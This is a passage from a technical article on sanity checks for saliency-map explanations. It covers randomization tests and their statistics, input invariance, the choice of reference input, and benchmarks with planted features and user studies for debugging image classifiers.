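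Smooth MPRT assumes the noise is a nuisance for the test and not a real property of the explanation. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that this is debatable, because users of the explanation method will see the noisy map. The test also needs at least 50 times as many maps, and it makes the gradient harder to distinguish from SmoothGrad, which already averages over noisy copies.

Efficient MPRT does without a similarity measure. It compares the complexity of two maps:

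1. Compute a map e from the trained network and sort its scores into B bins of equal width.
2. Calculate the entropy ξ(e) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. Entropy is low if most pixels are in a few bins and high if they are spread evenly.
3. Randomize all the weights, compute a new map ê, and calculate its entropy in the same way.
4. Report the relative increase, (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e).

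For example, suppose that 90% of the pixels in the trained network's map are in one bin and 10% in another. The entropy is 0.33 (using natural logarithms). If randomization spreads the pixels evenly over the two bins, the entropy rises to 0.69 and the score is about 1.13. Hedström and colleagues used 100 bins. A random number generator should score close to zero, because its maps are equally complex before and after randomization, so this test avoids the bias towards noise.

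But entropy doesn't depend on where the scores are. If a trained network's map marks a dog and the random network's map marks an equally small patch of sky, the histograms can be identical and the score zero, even though the map has changed completely. The test also assumes that a random network should have a more complex explanation. Hedström and colleagues justify this by noting that a random network spreads its predictions more evenly over the classes, but randomizing the weights can also make a map simpler. In some of their experiments, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and one form of layer-wise relevance propagation ranked slightly below random scores.

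Efficient MPRT ranked guided backpropagation above the gradient, contrary to the 2018 results. Nie and colleagues' analysis suggests a possible reason. Trained early filters remove patches without edges from the map, so randomizing those filters could raise the map's entropy even if the later layers have almost no effect.

Hedström and colleagues compared the tests by making small and large changes to the inputs or weights. Only the large changes should affect a test's results much. They combined the outcomes into a reliability score from 0 to 1. The table shows their scores averaged over four groups of explanation methods.

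| Data and network | Original MPRT | Smooth MPRT | Efficient MPRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST, LeNet | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

In each of the 16 combinations of group and network, at least one repair did better than the original, though often by less than the scores varied between runs. Efficient MPRT's advantage comes almost entirely from LeNet, a small network for pictures of digits and clothing. The reliability score also measures consistency, and a test can be consistent without measuring faithfulness.

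Other researchers have adopted Efficient MPRT. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) applied it to classifiers of satellite and aerial images, along with a test that compares the maps for two classes. The second test uses SSIM and rewards low similarity, so it brings back the bias towards noisy maps.

### Seeds and p-values

Binder and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the similarity score only to decide whether randomization affects an explanation, not to rank the methods that pass. Even this decision needs a control, because no single similarity value means "unchanged" for every method and dataset.

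In the three-input example, gradient times input had a correlation of 1 when signs were ignored, but other random weights could have given 0.5. If the weights come from a normal distribution centred on zero, about 84% of draws give 1 and the rest give 0.5, for an average of 0.92. A researcher who tried a single random seed (the number that determines the draw) would get either 1 or 0.5 by chance. Trying many seeds would also let the researcher compare the random networks with each other. Their average correlation is 0.87, so most of the similarity does not come from the trained weights.

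Lucatelli and colleagues ran this control with five seeds on a weather model. For two forecasts from Hurricane Laura in 2020, the trained model's integrated gradients maps resembled the random models' maps less than those maps resembled each other. The same was true of the rankings of input variables, such as temperature and humidity. The trained weights therefore changed the explanations more than another random draw did. In Sundararajan and Taly's experiment, the correlation between the trained network's maps and those of random networks was about the same as the control value of 0.424. This shows that the maps shared little except the pattern of the input, but it does not distinguish the trained network from another random one.

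A formal test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the data might contradict. The null hypothesis could be that the explanation does not depend on the weights. For a deterministic method, changing the weights disproves this if even one pixel changes, so rejecting it is not very informative. A more useful null hypothesis is that the trained network's map is no different from the maps that random weights produce. If this were true, nobody could pick out the trained network's map except by luck.

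To test this, a researcher first chooses a number to calculate for each network, such as the entropy of its map or its average similarity to the other networks' maps. The researcher then calculates it for the trained network and for m random networks. If k of the random networks have a value at least as extreme as the trained network's, the p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (m + 1)

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. Under that hypothesis, with one trained network and 99 random ones, each of the 100 networks has a 1 in 100 chance of having the most extreme value. The p-value therefore cannot be below 0.01, however different the trained network's map looks. Reaching 0.001 would take 999 random networks.

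Training more networks can be a better use of effort. If five trained networks all have lower entropy than five random ones, the p-value is 1/252, or about 0.004, because there are 252 ways to choose five networks out of ten. The conclusion would also apply to the training procedure, not just to one trained network.

Using more images does not have the same effect. Lucatelli and colleagues tested significance on 50 randomly chosen predictions and on the 50 with the largest errors, and corrected for multiple tests. Their p-values can be far below 0.01 because the tests treat each prediction as a separate sample, but every prediction comes from the same trained model and the same five random ones. The results are good evidence that the difference holds across this model's predictions, but much weaker evidence that it would hold for other random weights or another training run. *Scaling Vision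 Models* randomizes ten layers and uses 32 images with a single seed, so it cannot show how much its result depends on that seed.

A sanity check can fail a good explanation method if it uses too few random networks or the wrong statistic. With one trained network and five random ones, the smallest possible p-value is 1/6, so requiring a value below 0.05 would fail every method, including one that described the network perfectly. Signed correlation can be the wrong statistic because gradient maps from unrelated networks often have correlations near zero with each other. If the trained network's map also has correlations near zero with all of them, it will not stand out, even if it clearly follows the outline of a bird and the others are noise.

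Failing to reject the null hypothesis is not evidence that a method ignores the weights. To show that it does, a researcher has to decide beforehand how large a change in the explanations would matter for the intended use, and then run enough networks to show that the actual change is smaller. It would also help to include an edge detector, which should fail the check, and a method known to depend on the weights, which should pass.

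With enough networks, a statistical test can also detect changes too small to be useful. All ten methods that Hedström and colleagues tested changed to some extent under randomization, so all of them, including guided backpropagation, pass a test that checks only for any change. An engineer looking for damage in a network's last layers needs to know how much the map changes when those layers are randomized, which a p-value does not measure.

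## When an explanation should change and when it should not

The randomization tests assume that a network with random weights should have a different explanation from a trained one. Randomizing the weights nearly always changes the class scores. But a saliency map shows only which parts of the input affected the output, and those parts may be the same for both networks. If they are, the maps should be similar, and a test that penalizes similarity will reject an accurate method.

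### Digits with nothing else to mark

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) makes this argument about MNIST, much as one of the 2018 paper's reviewers had done for the test with shuffled labels. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network's output may well depend on the digit too, and a map that covers it would be accurate for both the random and the trained network. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that ImageNet has a milder form of the problem, because its photographs usually show one centred object that matches the label.

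They express the argument with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Its variables are the task T (a kind of image and a way of labelling it), the image X, the model M, which is either trained or random, and the saliency map S:

T → M, T → X, M → S, X → S

The task affects the model because the trained network learns from it, and it affects the image because researchers test the network on images from the same task. Besides the direct arrow from M to S, this creates a "back-door" path, M ← T → X → S. Such paths can produce misleading associations, just as hot weather raises both ice-cream sales and drownings. The usual remedy is to make the comparison separately for each task and then average:

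Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × P(T = t | X = x)

Here Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and the last factor is the probability that image x came from task t. If Λ(x) is not zero, the map depends on the model. Adebayo and colleagues' test is the special case with only natural tasks, such as naming the digit.

The causal graph is less convincing than the MNIST example, because the randomization test compares two maps of the same image, and holding the image fixed already blocks the back-door path. But the task still affects how much training changes the map, so a result from one task may not apply to another.

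Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should use a different part of the image than one with random weights. They tried the gradient, which passed the 2018 tests, and guided backpropagation, which failed them.

In the half-digit task, the bottom half of each MNIST digit is deleted with probability 1/2, and a network learns to tell altered digits from whole ones. For a whole digit, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for this network and a random one. If the half-digit task and the ordinary task are equally common, a whole digit has a 2/3 chance of coming from the ordinary task, where every digit is whole, and a 1/3 chance of coming from the half-digit task. The ordinary task adds almost nothing to Λ(x) for guided backpropagation, so Λ(x) is about a third of the difference from the half-digit task.

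In the added-shape task, each image contained a digit, with a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing added. One network learned to identify the digit and another to identify which shape, if any, had been added, both with 99% accuracy. Maps from both methods highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. Their maps for a random network looked different from those for either trained network.

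For their paired-image task, Yona and Greenfeld combined two small ImageNet photographs, one from a group of classes that included espresso and banana, the other from a group that included baboon and payphone. The correct label was always the class from the first group. They adapted a pretrained ResNet-18 to this task, reaching about 77% accuracy. In the example they show, both methods marked only the espresso for the adapted network, but marked both photographs for a random network and for the pretrained network before adaptation.

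Guided backpropagation therefore passes, as the gradient does. Yona and Greenfeld still think a method for debugging must depend on the model, but they conclude that this condition "may be too weak to provide meaningful distinctions" between existing methods.

Their experiments show that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned, but not that it depends on the later layers. They compared trained networks with completely random ones, and training on a new task changes the early filters too. A network that learns to find rectangles, for example, may acquire filters for straight sides. Guided backpropagation could respond to such filters, pass all three experiments and still miss a fault in the last layer. Keeping each trained network's early layers and randomizing the rest would test whether the later layers matter. The evidence is also limited to example pictures, with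 no similarity scores. So the experiments are a good reason not to reject a method because of MNIST results alone, but they don't overturn the finding that matters to an engineer looking for damaged weights.

### What random layers leave in place

Cascading randomization starts at the output, so for most of the test the early layers keep their trained weights. Binder and colleagues argue that these layers limit how much a faithful map can change. They were trying to explain why guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) do badly on this test but well on tests that hide parts of the image.

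A partly randomized network has the form f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ is the part with trained weights and g is the part with random ones. Suppose φ computes only x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Whatever g does with these two numbers, x₃ cannot affect the output, so a faithful explanation must give x₃ a score of zero before and after g is randomized.

Binder and colleagues tested whether this happens in a real network by keeping VGG-16's layers up to layer 12 and randomizing the others with five different seeds. LRP maps still marked faces, hats, the outline of a fish and a golfer's flagstick as important, and the surface of a lake, skin and grass as unimportant. An LRP map of the activations at layer 12, which does not involve the random layers, showed a similar pattern.

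The argument is exact only for pixels that the early layers completely ignore. A plain stretch of lake probably affects some activations a little, and random layers could give those activations more weight. The explanation method may also cause some of the similarity. Binder and colleagues used an LRP variant that favours positive contributions in the convolutional layers. Sixt and colleagues had found that with such variants, randomizing the later layers mainly makes whole regions of the map stronger or weaker.

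In some networks, such as a ResNet, the signal can also bypass randomized weights, because a skip connection copies a block's input and adds it to the block's output. Binder and colleagues randomized one convolutional layer in the last block of ResNet-34. The scores of all 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with their original values, and the LRP maps hardly changed. LRP can separate the relevance that passes through the skip connection from the relevance that passes through the weights. The skip part stayed practically the same, while the part from the weights changed a great deal but was too small to alter the overall map much.

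They describe this with an approximation,

f(x) ≈ A(x; θ) + B(x)

where θ stands for the random weights and B is the part that bypasses them. For example, let B(x) = 2x₁ + x₂, and let A change from 0.3x₁ − 0.2x₂ to −0.1x₁ + 0.4x₂ when the weights are randomized. The gradient changes from (2.3, 0.8) to (1.9, 1.4). It still ranks x₁ first, and it should, because the model still depends mostly on x₁. A method whose map changed completely would be wrong.

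This is a good objection to randomizing a single layer in the middle of a ResNet. It is a weaker objection to the cascading test, which first randomizes the layer that computes the class scores. Skip connections still carry features up to that layer, but none bypasses it, so randomizing it replaces the old scores.

The last of Binder and colleagues' arguments applies to any ReLU network. A unit in the lowest random layer receives both strong and weak activations from the trained layers below. Suppose every strong activation is at least K times as large as every weak one, and the random weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero. The weighted sum of the weak activations then equals or exceeds that of the strong ones with a probability of at most

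1/2 − (1/π) arctan(K/γ), where γ = √(number of weak activations / number of strong activations)

With groups of equal size, γ is 1, and K = 3 gives a probability of about 0.10. The proof in the supplement conditions this probability on the strong group's sum being positive. The theorem in the main text describes the joint event that the strong group's sum is positive and the weak group's sum is at least as large. The strong group's sum is positive half the time, so the joint probability is about 0.05. Neither figure quite fits a heatmap without signs, which depends on absolute contributions. The weak group's sum has the larger absolute value about 20% of the time.

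The conditional probability also depends on the sizes of the groups. If there are nine weak activations for every strong one, it rises from 0.10 to 0.25. But the brightness of a region in a heatmap depends on its average score per pixel, and for averages the same ratio lowers the probability to about 0.035. Binder and colleagues also estimated K and γ from the activations of three trained networks on 1,000 photographs and obtained fairly low probabilities, partly because many ReLU outputs are at or near zero.

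So strong activations usually keep dominating after randomization, and in methods such as gradient times input they also tend to receive the largest scores. However, the theorem covers only a single unit, and only in the random network. Training may have given a strong activation a weight near zero because the feature doesn't help with the task, or given a weak activation a large weight. Faithful maps of the trained and random networks would then differ. The signs of the contributions are also random, so a map that shows signs should still change considerably.

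Binder and colleagues accept that randomizing a model should change its explanations, but nobody knows by how much. They advise using the test only as pass or fail, both for this reason and because it is biased towards noise. They suggest measuring change only at pixels that the early layers respond to, and leaving out whatever passes through skip connections. They admit that these refinements are hard to define precisely, or have to be designed for each architecture. They also question what the top-down test measures in practice, since nobody deploys a network with random upper layers on purpose. Adebayo's example of someone accidentally resetting the weights is one answer, but it justifies the test only for debugging.

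*Playing the network backward* instead compares the calculations behind the maps. It treats methods such as the gradient and LRP as ways of distributing weight over paths from the output back to the input. A map adds up the paths that end at each pixel, so quite different sets of paths can produce similar maps. Under cascading randomization, a distance between the path distributions separated trained networks from random ones even where the maps looked alike. This helps locate where information is lost, but it does not help someone who sees only the map.

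### Photographs and sentences

Whether a map retains the structure of its input also depends on the kind of input. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran the cascading test on an Inception network for photographs and on BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to classify sentences as positive or negative. They computed integrated gradients with and without the usual multiplication by x − x′, the difference between the input and the reference input.

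For photographs, the maps made without the multiplier looked random from the third randomized layer onwards, and their SSIM with the original maps was about half as high as with the multiplier. For sentences, the explanations changed as soon as the top layer was randomized, with or without the multiplier, and their median cosine similarity to the original explanations was close to zero.

The difference arises from how software represents words. BERT turns each token (a word or part of a word) into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. People can't interpret these numbers one by one, so Kokhlikyan and colleagues added up the scores within each token. Suppose a token's embedding is (3, −2, 1) and the reference input is zero. Multiplying the embedding by a random average gradient of (0.5, 1, −0.5) gives the scores 1.5, −2 and −0.5, which add up to −1. Another random gradient, (1,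 −0.5, 0.5), gives 3, 1 and 0.5, which add up to 4.5. The embedding is a factor in every score, but the token's total can be positive or negative, and a sentence has no visible pattern like the outline of a bird in a photograph.

The choice of similarity measure also contributes to the difference, because Kokhlikyan and colleagues used SSIM for the photographs and cosine similarity for the sentences. When they applied Spearman correlation to the photographs, it fell to about zero once the last layer was random, with or without the multiplier. They averaged their results over only ten examples of each kind. Still, comparing maps with and without the multiplier, as they advise, is easy and shows how much of a map comes directly from the input.

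### The same model in different numbers

A test that methods pass when their explanations change cannot catch a method whose explanations change for no good reason. *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker et al., 2017) proposed a requirement for when explanations should stay the same, called input invariance. If a transformation of the input makes no difference to the model, it should make no difference to the explanation.

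The main example is a constant shift. Suppose a network's first layer computes w · x + b, and someone adds a fixed list of numbers m to every input. Changing the bias to b − w · m cancels the shift exactly, so every later layer receives the same values as before and the predictions stay the same. The table shows the effect of adding 5 to x₁ for the model 2x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 3).

| | Original | x₁ shifted by 5 |
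|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 3) | (6, 3) |
| Model | 2x₁ + x₂ | 2x₁ + x₂ − 10 |
| Output | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (2, 3) | (12, 3) |
| Integrated gradients, reference (0, 0) | (2, 3) | (12, 3) |

Gradient times input ranks x₂ first in the original version and x₁ first in the shifted one, although both versions describe the same case and give the same answer.

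Engineers often shift input values by a constant when they prepare data. Kindermans and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), then adjusted its biases to make a second network for values from −1 to 0. Both classified 98.3% of the test images correctly. The gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks. Gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with a reference of zeros gave different maps. In the shifted version white is 0, so gradient times input gives the white pen strokes a score of zero and can mark only the background. SmoothGrad gave identical maps only when the method it was applied to did.

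Passing this test is weak evidence on its own, since a blank map would always pass because it never changes. Guided backpropagation also passes, even though it largely ignores the later layers. Random noise fails this test but does very well on the randomization tests, so using both kinds of test rules out both blank maps and noise.

Kindermans and colleagues also showed that a shift can be chosen to produce almost any explanation. To make gradient times input return a desired map ŝ, they solve for the shift:

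m = ŝ / (∂f/∂x) − x

Suppose someone wants the map for 2x₁ + x₂ at (1, 3) to be (0, 10), which gives x₁ no credit. The formula gives m = (−1, 7). The shifted input is then (0, 10) and the corrected bias is −5, so the output is still 5 and gradient times input is (0, 10). Kindermans and colleagues used this method to make a hand-drawn cat appear in the explanation of a digit, limiting the shift to 0.3 per pixel to keep the digit visible. The cat is easy to notice, but they point out that a similar manipulation might go unnoticed in audio or text.

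The map (12, 3) is arithmetically correct. In the shifted model, x₁ contributes 12 to the sum, x₂ contributes 3 and the bias subtracts 10. But the map is misleading for someone who wants to know which part of a picture mattered, because how the software stores brightness is irrelevant to that question.

### Choosing the reference input

The test result for integrated gradients depends largely on the reference input. Kindermans and colleagues found that the method passed the MNIST test when the reference was a black image, defined as the lowest pixel value in the data. This reference shifts from 0 to −1 with the data, so the difference between image and reference stays the same. A reference of zeros does not shift, so it represents black in the original data but white in the shifted data.

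Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, replies that the comparison is unfair because the zero reference should be shifted in the same way as the images. When Tan shifted it, integrated gradients produced the original map again. In the linear example, the reference moves from (0, 0) to (5, 0), and integrated gradients again gives (2, 3).

The black image fails when the shift differs from pixel to pixel. Kindermans and colleagues showed this by adding a pattern of checkered boxes to every digit. The boxes then appeared in the integrated gradients map with either reference, because a reference with the same value at every pixel cannot match such a shift. Adding the same pattern to the reference should solve this too, since the pattern then cancels in x − x′ and the gradients along the path are the same as before. Yet Tan reports that this failed for a cross-shaped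 shift. A possible reason is that a convolutional layer has only one bias for each filter, which cannot cancel a shift that varies across the image. In that case the two models would no longer compute the same function, and their explanations would not have to match.

PatternAttribution passed even the checkered-box and cat tests because it chooses its reference from how inputs and outputs vary together in the data, which a constant shift does not affect. But Sixt and colleagues later found that its maps lose the influence of the later layers, so it has the opposite weakness to integrated gradients.

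Moving the reference along with the data keeps explanations consistent, but it doesn't show which reference to start from. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a medical model with a reference of zeros. A blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, but integrated gradients would give it no importance, because it equals the reference. The article also considers several alternatives to a black reference for photographs, each with a drawback. Using a blurred copy of the image makes the explanation favour fine detail, and the image furthest from the original in colour still contains a lot of information about the original. Random noise will match some pixels by chance, though averaging over many noisy references reduces this.

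Others define the reference by the model's behaviour. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) describes it as a neutral input on the decision boundary, where the model scores the classes equally, and Tan searches for the input that makes the model least certain. Such a point moves with the data, but there may be many such points. If a classifier outputs "yes" when 2x₁ + x₂ is positive and "no" when it is negative, then (0, 0) and (1, −2) are both on the boundary. For the input (1, 3), the reference (0, 0) gives the scores (2, 3), and (1, −2) gives (0, 5). Both pairs of scores add up to 5, and both references are neutral, so neutrality gives no reason to prefer one reference over the other.

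Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) argue in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that some of these conflicts are unavoidable. A ReLU network is linear within small regions of its input space, and they want a map to stay the same within each region, a property they call weak dependence. They prove that no saliency map can always have both weak dependence and completeness, which they define generally as being able to recover the output from the map and the input. A linear model with d inputs has d weights and a bias, so a map with d numbers cannot record them all.

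Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the conflict with a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a reference of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives (2.5, 3.5) at the input (1.5, 1.5) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). It ranks x₂ as more important at the first point and x₁ at the second, although both points follow the same formula, 3x₁ + x₂. They find this counterintuitive, but someone who wants to divide up the whole change in output from the reference might not, because most of the path to (1.5, 1.5) lies in the region where x₂ has more effect.

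Their method, full-gradients, has both properties because it also scores the biases. They designed it to pass a stricter version of the randomization tests, in which an explanation must change whenever the function the network computes changes. The gradient fails this version because adding a constant to the output changes the function but not the gradient.

Full-gradients, however, fail the test of Kindermans and colleagues. For 2x₁ + x₂ at (1, 3), the input part is (2, 1) and the bias part is 0. The shift leaves the input part unchanged but changes the bias part to −10. Whether this is a fault depends on what counts as the same function. The two models give different outputs for the same list of numbers, but the same output for the same picture. An engineer checking the stored weights may want an explanation that shows the new bias, while a doctor reading a scan needs one that does not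 depend on how the software encodes brightness.

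## Tests on models whose reasoning is known

A map can change when the model's weights change and still be wrong. If every gradient map were flipped from left to right, the flipped maps would do exactly as well on the randomization tests as the originals, because flipping two maps does not change how similar they are. But the flipped maps would mark the wrong side of most photographs. To catch an error like this, researchers need a model whose reasoning they know. They can build one by controlling the training data, as Yona and Greenfeld did with digits and added shapes. They can then alter the images to check that the model learned what they intended.

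### Objects pasted on scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of one photo collection and pasted them at random places in scenes from another, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Their benchmark, BAM, has 1,000 images for each pairing of ten object types with ten scene types. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, then removed either the object or the scene from the test images.

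| Test images | Accuracy of object network | Accuracy of scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object on scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so each network depends on its own part of the picture. Yang and Kim claim only that the objects matter far more to the object network than to the scene network. They do not claim to know how much any single pixel matters. A good saliency map should therefore give the object pixels higher scores for the object network than for the scene network. Grad-CAM showed the largest difference of the saliency methods. TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept the user defines with example pictures, did slightly better.

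They also trained ten scene-recognition networks, with a dog appearing in one scene class for the first network, two for the second, and so on up to all ten. A dog that appears only in bamboo forests helps a network recognise them, and deleting it lowered accuracy on those images from 97% to 78%. When every scene class contained a dog, deleting it lowered accuracy only from 95% to 93%. The dog scores from TCAV and Grad-CAM followed these drops closely, while guided backpropagation continued to highlight the dog's edges. Deleting the dog lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 points when it appeared in six scene classes or fewer, and by at most 2 points when it appeared in more, so the test mostly measures whether a method can distinguish two levels of importance rather than ten.

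Other tests check for false alarms. In the scene network, a pasted object should get a lower score than the piece of scene it covers, and the gradient and Grad-CAM met this condition most often. Yang and Kim also adjusted a dog-shaped patch until adding it to a picture barely changed any class score. In over 80% of the pictures, most of the other methods still gave the patch much higher scores than the scene behind it.

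Some of these false alarms may not be real errors, because a patch can leave the output unchanged when the effects of its parts cancel out. In the model f(x) = x₁ − x₂, changing the input from (0, 0) to (3, 3) leaves the output at 0, and gradient times input gives (3, −3), which is accurate. Yang and Kim kept only the positive scores, so the patch would look important. The rankings of the methods varied between tests. For example, the gradient gave few false alarms but barely distinguished the object network from the scene network.

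### Four planted bugs

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked which faults an engineer could find with a saliency map. They introduced four faults: a misleading background, wrong training labels, reset weights, and test images of a kind absent from the training data. For the reset weights they repeated the cascading test, and again found that methods that alter the backward pass were insensitive to the later layers.

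In the test with misleading backgrounds, every bird appeared in front of sky and every dog in front of bamboo. The trained network classified backgrounds with no animal correctly 97% of the time, which shows that it had learned the shortcut. Each of 15 explanation methods was scored by the structural similarity (SSIM) between its maps and an ideal map that marks the whole background and none of the animal, with 1 being a perfect match. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08.

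A more lenient comparison weighted the ideal map by the method's own map of the same background without an animal. Every method then scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and one of the two variants that had scored below 0.08 scored highest. This comparison partly measures whether a method treats the background the same way with and without an animal. A method could do that and still be wrong both times.

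The maps were less useful for finding wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels, then compared maps of the same image from a network trained with its correct label and one trained with the wrong label. The SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. An engineer could not pick out the mislabelled images this way, but the maps may still be accurate, for the same reason as in the 2018 test with shuffled labels.

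When a network was given images of a kind it had not been trained on, its gradient maps looked right but were wrong. For pictures of clothing, maps from a network trained only on digits had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.70 with maps from a network trained on clothing, but a rank correlation of about 0.001.

Fifty-four people then acted as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, predictions and maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each classifier. A normal classifier got median ratings of 4, 4 and 3 respectively, and one that relied on the background got 2, 2 and 3. Participants rejected the other faulty classifiers more firmly, but mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. The maps mattered most for the classifier that relied on the background,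 because its predictions did not reveal the bug, but some participants still recommended it. Adebayo and colleagues note that people might rely on maps more in a field where they cannot judge the predictions themselves.

### A signal that nobody suspects

An engineer who suspects that a model relies on the background knows which part of the map to check. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the harder case in which the engineer suspects nothing. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. For example, they added the tag to every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty.

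They checked each network by adding the signal to images it had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of the predictions switched to the planted class, they counted the network as relying on the signal. If fewer than 10% switched for any signal or class, they counted it as normal. The table gives the average SSIM for the tag in hand X-rays.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
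|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged image in the network that uses the tag, against an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tagged image in the normal network, against the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Untagged image, one network against the other | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

Of the methods tested, guided backpropagation marks the tag best when the network uses it, but also marks it most strongly when the network does not. A benchmark with only the first network would have ranked it first. The gap between the two rows is 0.21 for integrated gradients, 0.20 for guided backpropagation, 0.13 for SmoothGrad and 0.09 for the gradient, so with any of these methods a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the network uses it. A test with a planted signal needs a control network that does not use the signal, just as the 2018 tests needed a random network to compare with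 the trained one.

The last row is for an engineer who has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal the problem here. The two networks' maps look much alike with guided backpropagation and differ with the other methods. That difference would be a warning only if two normal networks usually had more similar maps, and an engineer with a single network has nothing to compare it with. The blurred background was hard to detect with any of the methods, even for someone looking for it.

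In a second user study, 200 people judged dog-breed classifiers with the help of SmoothGrad, TCAV, a ranking of the most influential training images, or no explanation. Half of them had trained a model before. Adebayo and colleagues warned one group about possible misleading signals and told the other nothing. The median ratings for the classifier that relied on a planted signal were:

| Explanation | Not warned | Warned |
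|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Only warned participants with TCAV rejected the faulty classifier. The explanations helped unwarned participants slightly. Those with SmoothGrad or TCAV gave a normal classifier a median rating of 4 and the faulty one a 3, while those without explanations gave both a 4. But a 3 is the middle of the scale and would probably not stop anyone from using the classifier.

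*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare explanations of any type on the task of detecting a signal that the user does not know about. It reaches the more hopeful conclusion that some of them may be effective.

### Rules that combine several objects

In BAM and the background test, the network relies on one region of the picture, but real networks may combine several. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) introduced a benchmark called SMERF to test this case. Its images are 64-by-64-pixel black squares with up to three white objects: a letter A or B, a large box and a small box. There are 12 possible combinations, and researchers can generate as many images of each as they like, so they can check that a network follows a rule by testing it on every combination.

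The networks were trained on seven rules. Under one of the two simple rules, the network should output 1 if the large box is present and 0 otherwise. One of the five complex rules depends on the small box. If the small box is present, the network should output 1 only if the large box is also present. If the small box is absent, the network should output 1 for a B and 0 for an A.

A method succeeded on a combination if more than half of the map's total score fell on the objects the rule used. Most methods did reasonably well with the simple rules, except the gradient, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and guided backpropagation. Adding an irrelevant object to the picture drew some of the score away from the relevant one, although the rule had not changed. With the complex rules, most methods put less than half of the score on the right objects on average, and only one method succeeded on every combination,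 for just one rule. Integrated gradients was among the best methods, but its maps highlighted nearly every object whichever rule the network followed, so nobody could have worked out the rule from them.

The gradient, which passed the 2018 tests, is thus among the weakest methods here. Some of the failures, however, depend on which map counts as correct. Under the complex rule above, an image with an A and a small box gets a 0. SMERF's correct map marks the small box, because its presence makes the letter irrelevant. But the image would still get a 0 if either object were deleted on its own. A map meant to show which single object the answer depends on could reasonably leave both unmarked, and SMERF would count it as wrong.

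A broader objection is that planted rules may not resemble what networks learn from ordinary data. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that results from such tests might not transfer to real cases, and calls for a shared collection of faulty models and misleading datasets. Yang and Kim accept that a method that does well on BAM may not do well on real photographs, but argue that one that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones too. Kim and colleagues support this with a further experiment, in which they replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. The methods' worst-case results got worse, and complex rules were still harder than simple ones. They see performance on SMERF as a rough upper limit on how well a method would do in practice.

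This is a good reply as long as the test is easy for the explanation method as well as the network. For instance, a box of 4 by 4 pixels may be smaller than one cell of Grad-CAM's coarse grid, so failing to isolate the box would not show that Grad-CAM also fails on a large tumour. The result for integrated gradients is more worrying, because its maps showed the objects clearly and still looked the same under different rules. Passing an easy test is much weaker evidence than failing one. In the 2020 tests, nearly all the methods marked the planted background, including several that ignore the network's later layers. Researchers have since also used synthetic data with planted features to test sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal activations as a few active units.

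### Several tests on the same X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight methods on real chest X-rays. They used 10,675 images for collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) and 14,863 for pneumonia. Nobody knew what the networks relied on, but the images came with outlines or boxes showing where the disease was.

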